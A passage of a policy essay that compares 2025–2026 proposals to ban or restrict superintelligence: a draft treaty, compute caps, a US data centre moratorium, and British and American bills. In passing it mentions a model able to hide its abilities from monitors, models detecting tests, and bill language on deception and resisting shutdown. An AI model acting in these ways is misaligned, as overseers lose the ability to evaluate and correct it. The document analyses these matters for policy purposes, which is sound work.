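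Inspectors would find it even harder to control what finished models do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to the creation of a superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Claude Opus 4.6 can do AI research suggests that this is less certain now. If models can do such research, inspectors must check what permitted models are working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

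### A moratorium on data centres

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

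The Senate text covers connected sites under common control if they are used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also covers such sites if they can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

The power test is precise but covers facilities unrelated to AI, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. It would also miss some powerful AI sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, a 20-megawatt site holds about 14,000 chips, which could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The phrase "at scale" would probably cover such a site, but its owner could dispute this in court.

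The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment
- local communities can reject new data centres, which receive no subsidies and create union jobs

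These conditions are clearer than the 2025 superintelligence statement about who decides, because only Congress can end the moratorium. They are also very demanding, since no law can easily guarantee that AI will displace nobody. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

The bill's findings quote the 2025 statement, but its conditions mostly concern jobs, utility bills and the environment. Even the safety review applies before release, not before training, so a company could satisfy every condition and still build a superintelligence. Sanders's office called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, but the bill would pause only the construction of data centres.

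Under the moratorium, companies could keep running their existing data centres, train models of any size in them, and do whatever research they liked. An existing site with 100,000 H100s could reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 117 days. Companies that already own large sites would gain an advantage over newcomers, much as old power stations did when the 1979 sulphur dioxide rule applied only to new ones.

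How tightly the bill would restrict those sites depends on what counts as "upgrading". *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, refers to "all new AI data center projects", but the bill itself also covers upgrades to existing sites. It does not specify whether replacing worn-out chips with newer ones is an upgrade. If it is, American computing capacity would gradually shrink, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If it isn't, owners could make their sites several times more powerful without building anything.

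The moratorium would be the easiest of the three proposals to verify, since a large building site is hard to hide. The Department of Energy could inspect sites, demand documents and deny future permits to violators, although the bill sets no fine. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would initially apply to almost every country. It would make it harder for American companies to move abroad, but it could not stop other countries from building data centres with their own chips.

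### What happens to useful work

The next table applies the three proposals to invented projects. For Aguirre, it considers only his caps and not the licences he would add.

| Project | Draft treaty | Aguirre's caps | Moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a general model for 30 days on 100,000 H100s it already has (2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Banned | Allowed, with a report | Allowed |
| A supplier trains a model to read hospital scans with 10²¹ FLOP on rented chips | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
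| A weather service builds a 25-megawatt liquid-cooled supercomputer | Allowed, possibly with inspections | Allowed | Banned |
| A university publishes a way to train general models with a tenth of the compute | Probably banned | Allowed | Allowed |

The first and last projects bring a superintelligence closer, and only the treaty would stop both. It would also stop many large general models that posed no danger. The moratorium would stop only the weather service's project, which is harmless.

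Aguirre replies to the objection about useful work by pointing to specialised systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the level at which even monitoring would begin under the treaty. He also expects companies to spend the money they save on improving smaller systems.

This answer works better for tasks that a narrow system can do than for work that needs broad knowledge. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He still favours waiting, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later if researchers learned to build more capable AI safely. That argument holds for a short delay, but Scher and colleagues allow for a halt of decades, and many people alive today would die before it ended.

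They reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators in other fields take strict measures against far smaller risks. Many researchers accept a figure of that size, but they base it on judgement, not on any record of accidents. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 could reasonably prefer Aguirre's looser caps, or no cap at all.

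## The British and American superintelligence bills of 2026

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would ban superintelligence and regulate some of what developers need to build it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Neither bill is likely to become law soon, but their drafters had to decide in detail what a ban would cover, a question campaigners had mostly left open.

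ControlAI, a campaign group run by Andrea Miotti, says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. It published the bill the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). An earlier draft from May, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, contains a full set of clauses, some of which may have changed since. The main definition probably has not changed, because Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a legal note on the introduced bill, gives it in almost the same words. However, the note may be based on the draft.

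### A definition by power over the state

The British draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is compared with people.

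A hacking system that is poor at everything else could therefore be illegal. The draft doesn't specify whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. British courts normally read a plural in a statute as including the singular, so defeating one would probably be enough.

The definition also depends only on what a system can do, not on whether people control it. Miotti's articles describe superintelligence as something nobody can control, but under ControlAI's draft a cyberweapon under full human control could qualify if it could shut down the country's police. The ban binds the Crown, meaning the government, so British intelligence agencies could not build such a weapon either.

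Nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat an army. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of precursor, each to a different degree.

| Precursor | What the draft covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of hardware designed mainly for AI | Suppliers keep records and report suspicions |
| Skills | Breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving them |
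| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody may do it |

A minister could add to each list by regulation. A regulation adding a resource would take effect unless Parliament voted against it, while one adding a skill or accelerant would need Parliament's approval. Either route is much faster than passing another statute.

Under the draft, the Home Secretary would designate compute suppliers, starting with the largest. Each would have to record its customers, how much compute they use and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. Designated suppliers would also have to report regularly on their total capacity and their biggest customers' shares of it. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its compute to commit an offence under the act. Banks have similar duties to report suspected money laundering. The draft sets no limit on compute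 and no threshold above which duties begin. It is unclear whether the rules would cover an American company that rents American chips to a British customer over the internet.

The draft doesn't specify a number of operations, so better training methods can't make it obsolete the way they weaken a compute threshold. But a supplier mainly sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is weak evidence of whether the customer is committing a crime.

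The ban on automated AI research applies when AI systems do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A developer might stay within the law by having an employee approve every stage. An employee who approved 200 plans in an eight-hour day would spend less than two and a half minutes on each. The draft's clause on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the research ban has no such wording. A court might reject rubber-stamping anyway, but the drafters could easily settle the point.

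### Intent, recklessness and the presumption of risk

The draft would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Automated AI research and work designed to materially improve one of the four skills would both count as facilitation, even if they brought nobody close to a superintelligence.

A person could also commit the offence through recklessness. There must have been a substantial risk that their work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence, and they must have either failed to consider that risk properly or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

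Prosecutors would find it hard to prove how likely a project is to lead to a superintelligence, so the draft presumes a substantial risk whenever the work has led to a material improvement in one of the skills. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability. The draft does not specify whether a defendant may rebut the presumption. A court could infer that a defendant may not, because the next subsection expressly allows "evidence to the contrary" and this one does not mention it.

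The next subsection would require the government to make developers filter training data, avoid rewarding models for the four skills, and manage other abilities likely to transfer to them. If a developer ignored these rules and the failure was materially connected with the risk, a court could treat that as enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

### A general model that gets better at hacking

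Suppose a British company trains a new general assistant. Its previous model could break into 20 of 100 test networks without human help, and the new one can break into 45. The new model is far from able to defeat the armed forces, so it is not a superintelligence under the draft. But most experts would call the improvement meaningful, and hacking is on the list of skills. The company's position then depends on how it trained the model.

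| What the company did | Clauses that apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded the model for successful hacking, to help customers find their own weaknesses | Intentional facilitation | Guilty |
| Trained it to program, and ignored the required precautions | Presumption of risk, recklessness through non-compliance, and a separate offence of ignoring precautions | Guilty unless there is convincing evidence to the contrary |
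| Took the precautions, saw hacking scores jump halfway through training, and carried on | Presumption of risk, and failure to act on test results | The court decides what a reasonable developer would have done |
| Took the precautions, stopped when the scores jumped, and told the authorities | Presumption of risk, and the self-reporting scheme | Probably not guilty |

The company in the first row could not plead good intentions, because the British draft rules out a defence based on benefits "of any kind". The draft also does not exempt authorised security testing, so a small firm that trains a narrow program to find security flaws in its clients' networks would risk the same conviction, even though the program could never do anything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals mainly to guide inspectors, whereas under the British draft, improving a listed skill can itself be the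 crime.

The company in the third row might argue that it had trained the finished model to refuse criminal requests and monitored its customers. OpenAI relied heavily on such safeguards when it released GPT-6 Astra. But in judging recklessness, the court would have to disregard additional precautions designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development, so refusals and monitoring would probably do little to help the company.

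The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction halting a company's work for six months, even if the company had broken no rule. The Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that a skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary could renew the direction after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons.

Except in that emergency power, the draft regulates how much a skill improves and sets no level at which the skill becomes dangerous. A start-up whose model went from breaking into 2 networks to breaking into 10 would have made a material improvement, while a company whose model had stayed at 90 networks for a year would not. The starting point for a completely new model is unclear. If it is zero, almost any capable general model has materially improved at something on the list.

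The other skills broaden the law's reach. "Financial resource acquisition" means the ability to obtain, without meaningful human direction, enough money or credit to acquire resources such as services or staff. An AI agent that runs an online shop profitably has some of this ability, and a developer who deliberately made it better at running the shop might count as facilitating superintelligence.

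Supporters can reply that the law has to apply well before anyone finishes a superintelligence. The draft also requires the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and the government would have to publish its reasons for thinking they restrict no more than necessary. But those protections apply only to the regulations on precautions, so they do not help a security firm that improves a hacking tool on purpose. Legislators could keep the early warning and spare such firms by exempting authorised testing and setting a minimum level for each skill.

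### Penalties, inspections and borders

An individual convicted of any of the main offences, including automating AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £40 billion could therefore pay £4 billion, plus up to £5.5 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate relevant models, data, code and hardware, and would normally order their destruction.

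Breaches of the supporting rules would carry lighter penalties. Suppliers that failed to keep records would pay a civil penalty, and anyone who deliberately gave false information about compute or precautions could go to prison for two years. Developers that ignored the required precautions would be fined, although the draft's clause on that fine refers to the wrong subsection.

Inspectors could enter premises, test any AI system there, and forbid the developer to watch or record the test. This addresses the weakness that Volkswagen exploited, though a model might still detect a test without the developer's help.

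The draft also protects people who report accidents or other people's offences, which could help uncover projects that no inspector knows about. But the government would have six months to set up these schemes, while the act would take effect after three. A developer who discovered a worrying result in between might not know whether it was safe to report it.

Work done wholly abroad would stay lawful. The law could apply to a model that London-based Google DeepMind trained on American chips if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. The company could avoid this by moving that work abroad. British customers could still use a foreign model that was better at hacking than anything a British company could safely train, because the ban on deployment covers only superintelligence.

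### America's ban: matching people or exceeding them

The sponsors of the American bill changed their definition of superintelligence during September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' announcement of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The definition in the release for the introduced bill covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the text reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

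The word "match" would have greatly widened the ban. Suppose a system does 60 of 100 tasks exactly as well as people and the other 40 worse. It matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban described in the early summary would have covered it. Most researchers would call it human-level AI, or close to it, rather than superintelligence. Several companies openly aim to build such systems, and many people who fear superintelligence would be happy to use them.

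The system does not exceed people at anything, so the later wording would allow it. But if its developer made it slightly better than people at 51 of the tasks, it would exceed them in most domains and become illegal. The definition does not require any particular margin, whereas the 2025 superintelligence statement concerned AI that would significantly outperform people. The introduced bill therefore permits human-level AI in principle but allows hardly any improvement beyond that level.

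The ban's reach also depends on which humans AI is compared with. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored far above the expert average on one set of virology questions, and a prosecutor who compared today's best models with a typical adult could find many more such results. If the comparison is with the best human in each field, today's models are still some way from being banned. A court could choose either reading, and anyone who guessed wrong could face up to 20 years in prison.

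The early summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. That would have made a developer responsible for a lawful model that others could turn into an unlawful one, which matters most for open-weight models. The later release omits this language.

A second definition covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This definition does not depend on human performance. It resembles the British definition but concerns humanity in general.

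The bill also deals with abilities short of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a strict ban on these abilities might already cover both Astra, which could hide its abilities from monitors when told to, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic treats as able to help people obtain chemical or biological weapons.

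The early summary suggests milder treatment for some abilities than for superintelligence. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, but only the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

### A pause that ends when a department opens

The bill's pause is based on an input, the amount of computation used in training. Stan reports, from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, that it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

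The pause is a much heavier consequence than any American law now attaches to compute. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, would use a threshold ten times higher, and only to select models for testing. More than 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, so the pause would immediately affect every leading developer.

The threshold would not stop all progress. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second could complete a run just under it in about 115 days, and better training methods would let such runs produce more capable models each year. The sponsors also want to punish attempts to circumvent the pause. That might catch a company that split one large run into two, but a company that found a more efficient method would be obeying the law.

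The length of the pause would depend on people who might not share the sponsors' aims. A president could shorten it by filling the department quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Even without such tactics, new agencies can take years to get going. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. The permanent ban would remain whatever happened to the pause.

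The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Recklessness would be enough to convict certain company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The threat of losing the whole business would deter a rich developer more than most fines would, because no expected profit from a forbidden model could make up for that loss.

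### Two ways to join an outcome to inputs

Both bills combine a permanent ban on a result with rules about what leads to it, but the combination works differently.

| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden result | AI able to defeat British authorities and seriously damage national security | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Role of compute | Suppliers monitor it | At 10²⁵ operations, triggers the pause and later the need for a charter |
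| Role of lesser abilities | Improving them can be a crime or evidence of recklessness | Having them can make a system illegal, according to Roll Call |
| Who decides before release | Nobody, unless the government intervenes | The new department |
| Longest prison term | Life | 20 years |

In the British draft, the precursors mainly help prosecutors prove a crime. A developer needs no permission to train a model, but risks a court later finding the project reckless. Under the American bill, once the pause ended, a developer of a large model would get an official decision before starting. That would give companies more certainty and let officials stop a bad project earlier, but it would require the department to judge plans for models that do not yet exist.

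A very efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would escape the American pause, though not necessarily the bill's ban on dangerous abilities. The British draft could cover it on the basis of its abilities, whatever its size. But inspectors could ask every developer a clear question under the American threshold, while two experts could disagree in good faith about whether a British model had materially improved. Legislators could combine the strengths of both by requiring a licence above a compute threshold and allowing the regulator to call in smaller models that showed particular abilities, much as the EU can already classify smaller models as posing systemic risk.

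### Objections and replies

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. The government also rejected a separate proposal in the House of Lords for an emergency "kill switch". According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office argued that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" because people could still develop or misuse AI elsewhere.

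That objection applies to any national ban. Britain could stop British companies and still suffer from a superintelligence built in another country. Sobel answers that domestic law is a first step towards an international one. The draft would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold at least one ministerial meeting every six months. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that delay would make people more likely to lose control of AI, and that Britain should use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue the matter.

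*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the British bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

Burnham later moved closer to Sobel's view of the danger. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles he wants other countries to accept. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. These principles set standards for how companies build AI, but none forbids building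 a superintelligence. A developer who could demonstrate control would satisfy the first principle, but Sobel's bill would still prohibit the system if it had the power to defeat the state.

President Trump presents superintelligence as a race with China, and Roll Call quotes him as telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause unless other countries join. The American bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping. But the pause would begin immediately, without waiting for China. People who favour a treaty could therefore oppose the bill if they think Chinese companies would soon overtake paused American ones, or support pausing first if they think the next models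 might escape anyone's control.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar told critics of the bill's breadth that it would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause smaller and specialised systems, but the largest general models, and any medical research that depends on them, would have to wait for the department.

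In their announcement, the sponsors also list earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and complain that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI did pause some training in 2026. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and Anthropic weakened its pledge in February. Casar objects that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

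### Where the bills stand

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. Parliament listed its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. Backbench bills compete for a few hours of debate on Fridays, and a single MP can usually block one that the House has no time to discuss. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills very rarely become law because parliamentary time is short. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says this one is unlikely to progress much further without government support. The bill lapses if it has not passed when the parliamentary session ends.

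The American bill was still in committee in early November. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities, which had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce theirs, which would give them another chance to specify whose performance a machine must exceed, and by how much.
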